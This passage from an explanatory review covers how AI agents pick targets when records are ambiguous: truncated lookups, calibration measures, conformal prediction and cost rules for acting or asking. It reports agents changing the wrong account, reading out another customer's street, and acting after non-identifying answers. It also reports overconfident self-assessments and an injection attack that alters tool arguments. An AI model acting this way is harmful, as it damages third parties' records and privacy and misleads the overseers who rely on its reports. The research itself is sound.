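| Masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |
| Only one customer | – | – | – | 66.0% |

The complete lookup reduced wrong changes because agents could see that there were two accounts. But to tell them apart, agents mostly opened both profiles and then often repeated details from the wrong one. Masking the addresses removed most of the need to open profiles but created a different leak, because agents read out both streets and asked the shopper to choose. How often this happened depended on the model. When the second customer came first, Claude Opus 5.5 named the other street in 1 of 37 eligible conversations and GPT-6.1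 sol in 31 of 37.

The street check's zero rates of wrong-account changes and leaks follow from its design. If the shopper gives their true street, the agent never receives the other account, so it can't change that account or leak anything from it. Only the completion rate needed an experiment, because it might have fallen if agents had failed to ask for the street or mishandled the error message. It stayed within a point of the rate with one customer, and no agent fell more than 6 points below its own one-customer rate.

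The street check tells the agent which detail to ask for and withholds the accounts until it has that detail, but the test doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The complete lookup with an instruction to ask for the street might do nearly as well. The test also didn't include shoppers who lie about their street or don't know it. Anyone who knows a customer's name and address could pass the check, so it can distinguish two honest customers but can't replace a login.

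### How often real tools hide a match

The collisions in the reservation tasks and the retail test were all constructed, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents change the wrong record in ordinary use. That rate also depends on how often two records fit a request and how often the search fails to show both.

Zhao and colleagues surveyed the source code of 418 lookup tools from benchmarks, agent toolkits, and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Among the toolkit and MCP tools that limit how many results they return, 40% (85 tools) gave no sign that there might be more. For 73 of those 85, the underlying service supplied such a sign, but the tool discarded it. For example, the payments company Stripe marks a customer list as incomplete when there are more customers, but one tool built on its service drops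 the mark.

This matters less in a case like Sophia Silva's, where two customers match, because 79 of the 85 tools return at least ten records before cutting anything off, so both customers would appear. Only four of the 418 tools clearly return just the first of several matches, and three of those are in benchmarks. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, and a language model did the labelling, so the survey shows that the problem exists in deployed tools but not how common it is.

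Long result lists are a more likely source of trouble, because an agent that receives only the first part won't see the rest unless it asks. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that passes coding agents results from services such as code hosts and project trackers. After receiving a shortened result, the agents never requested the next part. The finding comes from a single deployment, and nobody has confirmed it elsewhere. But Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found similar behavior in four models given a tool for recovering old results that the system had removed to save space. The models rarely used the tool, and it didn't improve their accuracy.

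The newest models in the reservation tasks, by contrast, fetched the second record every time. Differences between models may explain part of this, and so may differences between situations. When a search reports two reservations but the user asked about "the" reservation, the agent has a specific reason to look further. A coding agent that receives the first 50 of 200 files may already have what it needs, or have no reason to think it needs more.

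Even strong models sometimes mistake a partial list for a full one. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran a benchmark of office tasks in which many searches return at most five results. The tool descriptions state this limit, but models still occasionally received five calendar events, assumed there were no others and stopped. Harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5, though part of that fall may come from corrections to the benchmark and from models having seen its public tasks in training. The remaining search errors resemble those in the reservation tasks, where the newest models still acted in 38% to 81% of runs when only the description stated the limit.

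A match can also be lost after the search tool returns it, because the software around the model, often called a harness, may shorten a long result before passing it on. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults and found that its harness had shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. The harness kept the first part of each and deleted the rest, even though the longest prompt used less than 6% of what the model could accept. In one replay of a real system's data, this removed all 128 entries of the list that contained the evidence of the fault.

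In a controlled test, that agent usually compensated for the missing text. When the cut removed the faulty process from every list, the agent still named the process in all 15 runs because the evidence also appeared elsewhere, but it made 43% more tool calls than it did with intact results. A second Sophia Silva at the end of a long customer list might not appear anywhere else. Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven agent frameworks and found two with general-purpose functions that cut text by position, regardless of its structure. One keeps only the first 500 characters, and the other removes the middle of anything longer than 20,000 characters.

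MCP has no standard way for a tool to mark its results as partial. In the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a finished call is labeled "complete" even if a search returned only one of two matching customers, because the label describes the call and not the data. Software can page through long lists, but Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) limits this to "list operations", such as listing the available tools. The developer of a customer search has to add their own count or "more results" marker.

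The July version offers a standard way to build something like the street check. A tool can pause partway through a call to request a missing value or a confirmation from the user, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A lookup that finds two customers could request the street this way, and the application would then repeat the call with the user's answer. The street check in the retail test used an ordinary error message and left the agent to ask, so its completion rate may not carry over to this method.

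## Measuring how sure an agent is of an inferred value

Even when a search returns every match, the agent may not know which one the user meant. If it finds both Alex Chen and Alex Kumar, it can estimate how likely the user is to have meant each of them, and send the email only if one is likely enough. How likely is enough depends on how much harm a wrong email would do. But agents' estimates are often unreliable, and no cut-off works well with an unreliable estimate.

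### Confidence against accuracy

Calibration is agreement between an agent's confidence and how often it is right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call an estimate calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Suppose an agent chooses the recipients of 100 emails and attaches a confidence to each choice. In this made-up example it is overconfident at every level:

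| Confidence | Emails | Right recipient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

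ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of predictions in group g, and N is the total. For the emails, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.16, so the agent's confidence is off by 16 percentage points on average. The result depends on the group boundaries, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of boundaries can change which method looks best.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the value was right and 0 if it was wrong:

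Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

At 95% confidence, a wrong recipient adds about 0.90 to the sum and a right one adds 0.0025. The emails score 0.22. Lower is better for both measures.

An agent should also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The common measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right value has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for the emails is 0.64.

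An agent can rank its choices perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives 99% to every right recipient and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1. But if 30% of its choices are wrong, its ECE is about 0.3, and anyone who takes "98%" at face value will send every email that has a wrong recipient. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite example of a model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 50%. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help decide which calls to run.

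Bad calibration is much easier to repair than a bad ranking. With records of past emails, a developer could replace a confidence of 95% with 80%, 80% with 60%, and 60% with 50%. On the same emails, that would cut ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.19, but AUROC would stay at 0.64 because the order of the cases wouldn't change.

### Four ways to score an argument

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token it might write next. These probabilities can be combined to score any argument. Suppose Alex Chen's address takes ten tokens. The model gives 60% to the one that distinguishes Chen from Kumar and 99% to each of the others, which are easy to predict. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives about 55%, but averaging them gives about 95%, because the nine easy tokens outweigh the one that identifies the person.

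Ye and colleagues compared scores of this kind on eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters that turned single requests into function calls. Multiplying the token probabilities (in practice, adding their logarithms) separated right calls from wrong ones best, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined tasks. Averaging them reached 0.71 and gave badly overconfident scores. The average token in these calls had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to ordinary factual questions. The function's description determines much of a call, so the uncertainty is concentrated in a few tokens. In one wrong call, a model looking up the value of a Rodin sculpture added an unwanted argument, the year 1882, and the word "year" was one of the few tokens with a low probability.

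Some of the uncertain tokens are irrelevant, such as quotation marks that could be either single or double. When the researchers left out tokens used only for formatting, a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.091. AUROC rose only to 0.78, a change they couldn't distinguish from chance.

Token probabilities have two other weaknesses. They aren't available for many of the strongest models. And if a model reasons before it acts, the probabilities in its tool call may not reflect its doubt about the value. Once it has written that "Alex" must be Chen, it will copy Chen's address with near certainty, so the probabilities in the call measure how reliably it copies the address rather than how sure it was that "Alex" meant Chen.

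A developer who can't see token probabilities can run the model several times, with some randomness, and count the answers. If seven of ten runs choose Chen, Chen scores 70%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

Deciding whether two runs agree can be difficult. "12 Park Ave" and "12 Park Avenue" are the same address, but a plain text comparison counts them as a disagreement. In the function-calling tests, runs often differed only in quotation marks or the order of arguments. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 when the researchers compared the exact text and 0.74 when they compared the structure of the calls. Record identifiers mostly avoid this problem because each has only one spelling. A comparison can also wrongly count different values as the same. Alex's work and private addresses belong to the same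 person, but the user may not want a confidential document to go to both.

Repeated runs can also produce the same mistake. Because the models gave most tokens a probability near 1, ten runs often produced equivalent calls, right or wrong. With more randomness or 30 runs, semantic entropy was about as good as plain token probabilities on requests that the available functions could satisfy, but it took 10 to 30 times the computation.

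The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three places for the answer: the last field of the tool call, a separate tag before the call, and an extra request to the model after each step. All three showed the same overall trend. The main version asked how likely the step was to yield valuable information, not whether an argument was right, so a developer who wants to check an inferred value, such as a message's recipient, has to ask about that value specifically. This method works with any model, but models tend to be overconfident.

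With a list of candidates, the agent can also use the margin between the two most probable ones. The developer labels the candidates A, B and so on, asks the model to pick one, and reads the probability of each label. If Chen gets 62% and Kumar 35%, the margin is 27 points. If they get 90% and 8%, it is 82 points. Because each label is a single token, the length and spelling of the addresses no longer matter. But a model may favour some labels regardless of what they stand for. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B. Shuffling the candidates and averaging the results would reduce this bias.

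The margin also depends on the list of candidates being complete. If a search returns only one of two Sophia Silvas, the agent has no second candidate to compare with the first. The other scores fail here too, because the proof by Zhao and colleagues covers any score computed from the request and the search results.

An agent can't tell what to do next from a low score alone. Before any search, a 50% score for Alex Chen may mean that the agent doesn't know who works at the company, which a lookup could settle. After a complete search, the same score may mean that two people fit equally well. Lin and colleagues recommend that the agent retrieve information when it lacks a fact and ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous, and they note that a single number doesn't show which case applies.

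### Why each argument needs its own score

If a call has four arguments, each with a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the whole call is right with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Nearly one call in five would then contain a mistake, even though every argument looks safe.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the agent has misunderstood which launch the user means, it is likely to get both the recipient and the document wrong. For two arguments with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being right, the chance that both are right is:

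P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two successes. For the Alex email, with the recipient and the document each right nine times in ten, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that both are right from 81% to 85.5%. For four arguments at 95%, the whole call could be right anywhere from 80% of the time, if no two errors ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Lin and colleagues use the formula for successive steps of a task rather than arguments. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, they found that the successes were positively correlated, so multiplying the separate success rates gave too low a figure.

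Overconfidence has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. If the agent states 95% confidence in each of four arguments but is right only 80% of the time, as in the email table, the product of the stated figures is 81%. The actual chance that all four are right is 41%, assuming errors are independent.

A single score for the call also doesn't show which argument is weak. Three arguments at 99% and one at 84% give a score of about 81%, and so do four at 95%. A correct answer from the user about the 84% argument would raise the score to about 97%, while a correct answer about one of the four at 95% would raise it only to about 86%.

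Averaging errors over all arguments is worse, because most arguments in a typical call are harmless. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes an agent's tool call, but the arithmetic applies to any kind of error. About 12% of the arguments in the paper's data determined the target of an action. A 1% limit on errors across all arguments would therefore allow errors in about 8% of the target arguments (0.01 / 0.12), if all the errors fell there. Something close to this worst case occurred on one benchmark with a 10% limit across all arguments. The overall error rate was only 2.9%, yet every target argument that an attacker had changed got through.

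### How overconfident agents are

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked a separate agent built on the same model to review each result and estimate the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
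| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated successes from failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex, telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while rescaling the original estimates reduced it to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change how the estimates rank the results, so with an AUROC of 0.58 they would still be of little use for choosing which results to check.

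The agents also made estimates before starting, when they had seen only the task and the existing code. These estimates ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5), although the differences could be due to chance. This may be because a plausible-looking result reassures the reviewer. Something similar could happen with inferred values, since an email to Alex Kumar looks sensible once the agent has written it.

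These figures are for whole tasks, which typically required changes to several files, and for models that their makers have since replaced. Judging whether "Alex" means Chen is a much narrower task, and current models may well be better at it. Still, other agent studies have found similar results. Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

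One alternative is to train a separate, simple model to predict success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, took 48 measurements from the token probabilities of an agent's entire run, such as how confidence changed from step to step, and fitted a logistic regression to them. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the regression had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.121 for stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.655. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.656.

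The improvement on SimpleQA is better evidence than the result on HLE that the extra measurements contain useful information. On HLE, AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, and since the agents got most of the questions wrong, a predictor that gave nearly every answer a low score would also have a small ECE.

In the function-calling tests where requests needed several calls and some of the functions offered were irrelevant, refusing the 30% of requests with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 79% on all requests to 86% on the rest. Out of 100 requests, that means the agent held back about 11 wrong results and 19 right ones, and let through about 10 wrong ones. The models were small, and in the sample requests the user stated the important values, such as the base and height of a triangle. The test therefore doesn't show how well these scores would work when the agent has to infer a value,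 such as which of two people with the same name the user means.

### Search tools and false confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that using a tool can help an agent judge whether it is right, depending on the tool. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after training to use the tool. The tool was web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

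| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (factual) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (factual) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident. The researchers suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model takes this as support for its answer. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It paired search only with factual questions and code only with mathematics, so the type of question may explain part of the difference. A model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is also still very overconfident.

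Like a web search, a contact search returns an error if the query is malformed, but not if the agent picks the wrong Alex. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, where the lookup returned the wrong customer, agents usually carried on without questioning the match. That fits the explanation, although the test didn't measure the agents' confidence.

Xuan and colleagues then tried to train the overconfidence away. Their method, Calibration Agentic RL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high reward. The model must state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. A simple reward subtracts the Brier penalty from a point for being right:

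reward = y − (q − y)²

The trouble is that a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong one. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by answering badly and admitting it. With this reward, ECE on NQ fell to 0.091, but accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. The researchers' own version separates right answers from wrong ones:

- Right answer: reward = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- Wrong answer: reward = −β₂q²

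The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the model's stated confidence, q, affects the reward. A right answer now scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so a right answer always scores higher. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)). When the two constants are equal, this simplifies to q = p, so the reward encourages the model to report its confidence honestly. If β₂ is larger, the model does best by understating its confidence.

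With this reward, accuracy on NQ rose slightly to 45.5%, ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303, and AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. On factual questions from a set not used in training, ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The better AUROC is the more important result, because rescaling couldn't have produced it. The fall in ECE is harder to judge, because the researchers compared their method with rescaling at a fixed setting, and rescaling fitted to the data might have done much better. Even after training, confidence on NQ was off by about 30 points. The largest model they trained had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models behind most commercial agents.

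*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a reward that ties confidence to correctness, and reports fewer unsupported tool calls.

### Returning a set of candidates

Instead of improving the score, a developer can measure how unreliable it is and allow for that. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of candidates that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. For inferred targets, it would go like this:

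1. Collect n past requests for which someone has recorded the target the user meant.
2. For each one, compute a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right target. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q̂.
4. For a new request, keep every candidate in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

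With 99 past requests and an error rate of 10%, q̂ is the 90th score. If q̂ is 0.70, the agent keeps every candidate with a confidence of at least 30%. If Chen has 62% and Kumar 35%, both stay in the set and the agent asks the user. If Chen has 90% and Kumar 8%, only Chen remains and the agent sends the email.

The guarantee is:

P(right target is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The 90% guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest old score. The model's confidence doesn't need to be calibrated, or even sensible, for this to be true, but a poor score makes the sets large. If the confidences were random noise, the agent would meet the 90% target only by keeping most of the candidates, and it would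 ask about nearly everything.

Ren and colleagues used this method in 2023 for robots that follow instructions phrased like everyday speech. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes up to four actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model's probabilities for the five labels serve as the confidence scores. If exactly one option meets the confidence threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

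In kitchen tests with a real robot, the system was set to reach an acceptable plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87% and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it reached an acceptable plan in only 62%. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw confidences until they passed a threshold, also reached 87% but needed help in 81% of trials. The system has to ask more often when the model's confidences are weaker. In a version without the physical robot, it also met the target with GPT-3.5, but needed help in 86% of cases.

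The guarantee covers all requests together. It doesn't separately cover the ones where the agent acts without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33% of trials, and 13% of all trials ended without an acceptable plan. If all those failures happened when it didn't ask, it was wrong in 39% of the choices it made alone. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, though the true figure may be much lower. Some failures could have happened when the robot did ask but its set left out every acceptable plan, and in those cases the person would have stopped it.

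It also depends on several assumptions:

- New requests must resemble the old ones. If the company hires three more people called Alex, or the developer changes the search tool, the old cut-off may be wrong.
- Someone must have recorded what users really meant. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 examples for tasks with several steps.
- People must answer the agent's questions correctly. The robot experiments assumed that they always did.
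- In longer tasks, each step changes what the agent sees next, so the steps are not independent draws from one source. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps, using the lowest confidence in each sequence.

Even when all of this holds, the 90% is an average. An agent could include the right person 99% of the time when a name is unique and 60% of the time when several people share it, and still meet the target if shared names are rare. The obvious remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each kind of case. Rahman and colleagues protect target fields this way, giving each kind of argument its own error limit and calibration data. With a 1% limit, errors in target fields stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six models.

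Setting a separate error limit for each kind of field requires enough examples of that kind. With n examples, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit takes at least 99. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 target fields per model, but at most 22 contained passwords or other credentials, so they had to pool such rare fields with others. A developer who wants to guarantee a 1% limit for bank account numbers would need about a hundred past payments for which the correct account is known, and they would have to be similar to the ones the agent will make next.

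## Deciding whether to act, look further, ask or stop

Whether an agent should act on a guess depends on how confident it is, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble it would take to find out what the user meant. If an agent is 90% sure that "Alex" means Alex Chen, it can reasonably save a draft addressed to Chen, but deleting Chen's account would be reckless.

### The cost rule

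Let p be the probability that the agent has picked the right target, L the loss if it hasn't, and q the cost of a question that settles the matter, including the user's time and any delay. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs q, and the agent then acts on the right target. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than q, which means:

p > 1 − q/L

Only the ratio of q to L matters, so a developer can set q to 1 and measure losses in questions. The losses in this table are made up:

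| Mistake | Loss (L) | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the weather for the wrong city | 0.5 | None |
| Saving a draft to the wrong person | 5 | 80% |
| Sending an internal email to the wrong colleague | 100 | 99% |
| Deleting the wrong folder | 1,000 | 99.9% |

At 90% confidence, the agent should save the draft without asking, because the expected loss is only half as bad as asking a question. It should ask before sending the email or deleting the folder, where the expected losses are 10 and 100 times as bad as asking. It should never ask about the weather, because the question would be worse than the mistake.

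The rule depends on the user's answer resolving the uncertainty, which doesn't always happen. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, where two customers shared a name and zip code, the two newest models made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the account, and ten followed an answer that couldn't have identified it.

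If a question has only probability s of settling the matter, and the agent otherwise goes with its best guess, the question is worth asking when q is less than s(1 − p)L. If s is one half, the threshold for the draft drops from 80% to 60%, because asking is less likely to help. But the user's inability to help would be an odd reason to go ahead with a deletion. The agent also has to compare the expected loss from acting with the loss from leaving the task undone, and stop if the second is smaller.

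### Looking before asking

A lookup may make the question unnecessary. Suppose it costs l and settles the matter with probability r, and the agent asks the user if it doesn't. The expected cost is l + (1 − r)q, compared with q for asking straight away. The lookup is therefore worth trying first when:

l < rq

If a question is 50 times as burdensome as a search, the search is worth running whenever it has more than a 2% chance of settling the matter. Most searches for a second Alex, or for other jobs the user has running, should easily exceed that chance.

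A lookup can also be worthwhile when the agent is confident enough to act without asking. It then avoids the expected loss from a wrong action instead of the burden of a question, so it is worthwhile when l < r(1 − p)L. If the agent is 99.95% sure about the deletion with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is half the burden of a question, so the agent shouldn't ask. But a search with a fiftieth of the burden of a question is still worth running if it has more than a 4% chance of settling the matter. Such a check would have helped the developer whose mirror contained junctions, however sure the agent was of the folder.

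The value of l should include both time and the risk of a leak like those in the retail test, where agents opened a second customer's profile and repeated details from it.

### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose an agent states 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, and a mistake is as bad as asking 10 questions. Acting is better than asking when the chance of being right is above 90%, so the agent acts. If it were right 95% of the time, acting would on average be half as bad as asking, but at 80% it is twice as bad.

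Overconfidence does more damage when the stakes are higher. If a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 1,000, an agent that claims to be 99.95% sure but is wrong 1% of the time has an expected loss of 10, not the 0.5 it calculated. A gap that small in confidence would barely show up in the calibration measures, and it's hard to detect by testing. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than once in 1,000 deletions, a developer would need about 3,000 test cases without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Few developers have 3,000 deletions with the right target recorded.

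Overconfidence also discourages lookups, because the agent underestimates what they could save. With the same 95% confidence and a loss of 10, the agent expects a search with a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter to save the equivalent of 0.05 questions on average, when it would really save 0.2. If the burden of the search is equivalent to 0.1 questions, the agent will wrongly skip it.

When a wrong action would cause a very large loss, the exact threshold is of little practical use, because nobody can tell a true probability of 99.9% from one of 99%. The agent does better to find a record that rules out the other candidates than to trust a high score.

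### From LookOut to language models

The approach goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a Microsoft system called LookOut. It read the email a user had open, estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, and decided whether to open the calendar for them. The probability came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

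Horvitz started with two options, acting and doing nothing. Let B be how much the user gains if the system acts when they want it to, and C how much they lose if it acts when they don't. The system should act when the probability that they want the action is above:

p* = C / (B + C)

If an unwanted calendar is four times as annoying as a wanted one is helpful, the agent should show the calendar only when it is at least 80% sure the user wants it. This threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is more disruptive then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help matters more.

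Asking is usually better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one, so the option to ask creates two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The rule p > 1 − q/L gives the upper threshold. The lower one matters less when the user has requested the action, but it applies to steps the agent thought of itself, like the PocketOS deletion. The agent can drop such a step without asking if the user probably doesn't want it.

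Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extended the approach to language models and to questions that settle only part of the uncertainty. Their agent considers several possible questions and estimates the value of each:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

V is the expected reward from the best available action, given what the agent believes at that point. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts once no question is worth asking. For a question that settles which Alex the user means, the value is (1 − p)L, so this gives the same rule as before. A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, even if the agent is very unsure.

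The language model has to supply all the probabilities. It estimates how likely each candidate is, predicts how the user would answer if that candidate were correct, and revises its estimates for each possible answer.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two guessing games, flight recommendations, and online shopping requests with missing details. The agent earned a reward of 1 for identifying an animal in one game and 10 for diagnosing an illness in the other. The table shows combined scores for the two games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The competing methods either asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a confidence threshold, and the researchers picked the best setting for each penalty level.

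| Cost per question | Value of information | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

By the paper's count, the method matched or beat the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions across all the tasks. That is a good result because the competitors' best setting changed with the cost, and a developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance. On flights, the GPT model scored 0.35 with about 1.5 questions per request, while asking the best fixed number of questions, which was at least three, scored 0.32.

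But the method did worse at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 it would have done better by asking nothing. If an agent's probabilities are accurate and it asks only when a question is worth more than its cost, asking shouldn't, on average, make it do worse, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for illnesses than for animals.

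Dong and colleagues describe the method as needing no tuning, but someone still has to set the rewards and the penalty for asking a question. A guessing game's rules include these values, but for office work a developer has to decide how many questions are worth asking to avoid one misdirected email. A wrong guess in the tests merely earned nothing, so they don't show how the method would handle a harmful mistake, such as one with a loss of 1,000.

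### Setting a threshold directly

A developer who can't assign a number to every loss can choose a threshold instead. LookOut let users do this, and *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) offers a current version. Its guard, a separately trained model, reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The guard should ask when an action is acceptable in principle but its purpose or target is unclear, and refuse when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user meant.

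If refusing is the most probable choice, the guard refuses. Otherwise, it calculates:

P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The action runs if the result reaches a cut-off that the developer sets. The developer could set a high cut-off for a hospital and a low one for a personal notepad without retraining the guard.

This cut-off can't be set to 1 − q/L, because the guard's score doesn't estimate the probability that the target is right. The guard learned from examples that two language models had labelled, with the researchers settling disagreements, so its score estimates whether those labellers would have let the action run. Because one cut-off covers every action in a deployment, the guard must also have already learned from the labels that deleting something needs more certainty than drafting something.

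Chen and colleagues measure a model's over-ask rate, the share of actions labelled "execute" on which it asks, and its under-ask rate, the share of actions labelled "ask" that it executes. Neither rate is very informative alone. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest over-ask rate of the models they compared, at 3.7%, but it executed more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

### The look-or-ask standard

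Zhao and colleagues reject the idea of weighing a question against its cost. They propose that an agent may act only if every claim the action rests on meets at least one of three conditions:

- **Seen:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- **Answered:** the agent has asked about the claim, and the user has settled it or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has told the user about the doubt while the user can still undo the action.

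A request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits. To decide whether the agent has confirmed this, Zhao and colleagues consider every state the records could be in, given what the agent has observed. The assumption is confirmed if exactly one reservation fits in every one of those states. A search that returns only the first match leaves it unconfirmed, however unlikely a second reservation is.

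The idea that requests rest on claims comes from presupposition theory in linguistics. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without saying it. If a colleague says "I have to walk the dog", you accept that they have a dog, even if you didn't know. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Zhao and colleagues quote, wrote in 1979 that listeners supply a missing presupposition "provided that nobody objects". For an agent, a search result can serve as the objection. If the search finds two reservations under the name, it contradicts the presupposition in "the reservation for Sophia Silva" that there is only one.

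Presupposition theory explains which claims an agent should check, but it is less helpful in explaining why the agent must check all of them. People in conversation accept most presuppositions without evidence, which works well because misunderstandings are usually easy to correct. The look-or-ask standard is stricter because an unconfirmed claim stops the agent even when nothing contradicts it.

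### What the law expects of a human agent

Zhao and colleagues also draw on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. They cite section 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, an influential 1958 summary of American agency law. Under that section, an agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act and must get clearer instructions first.

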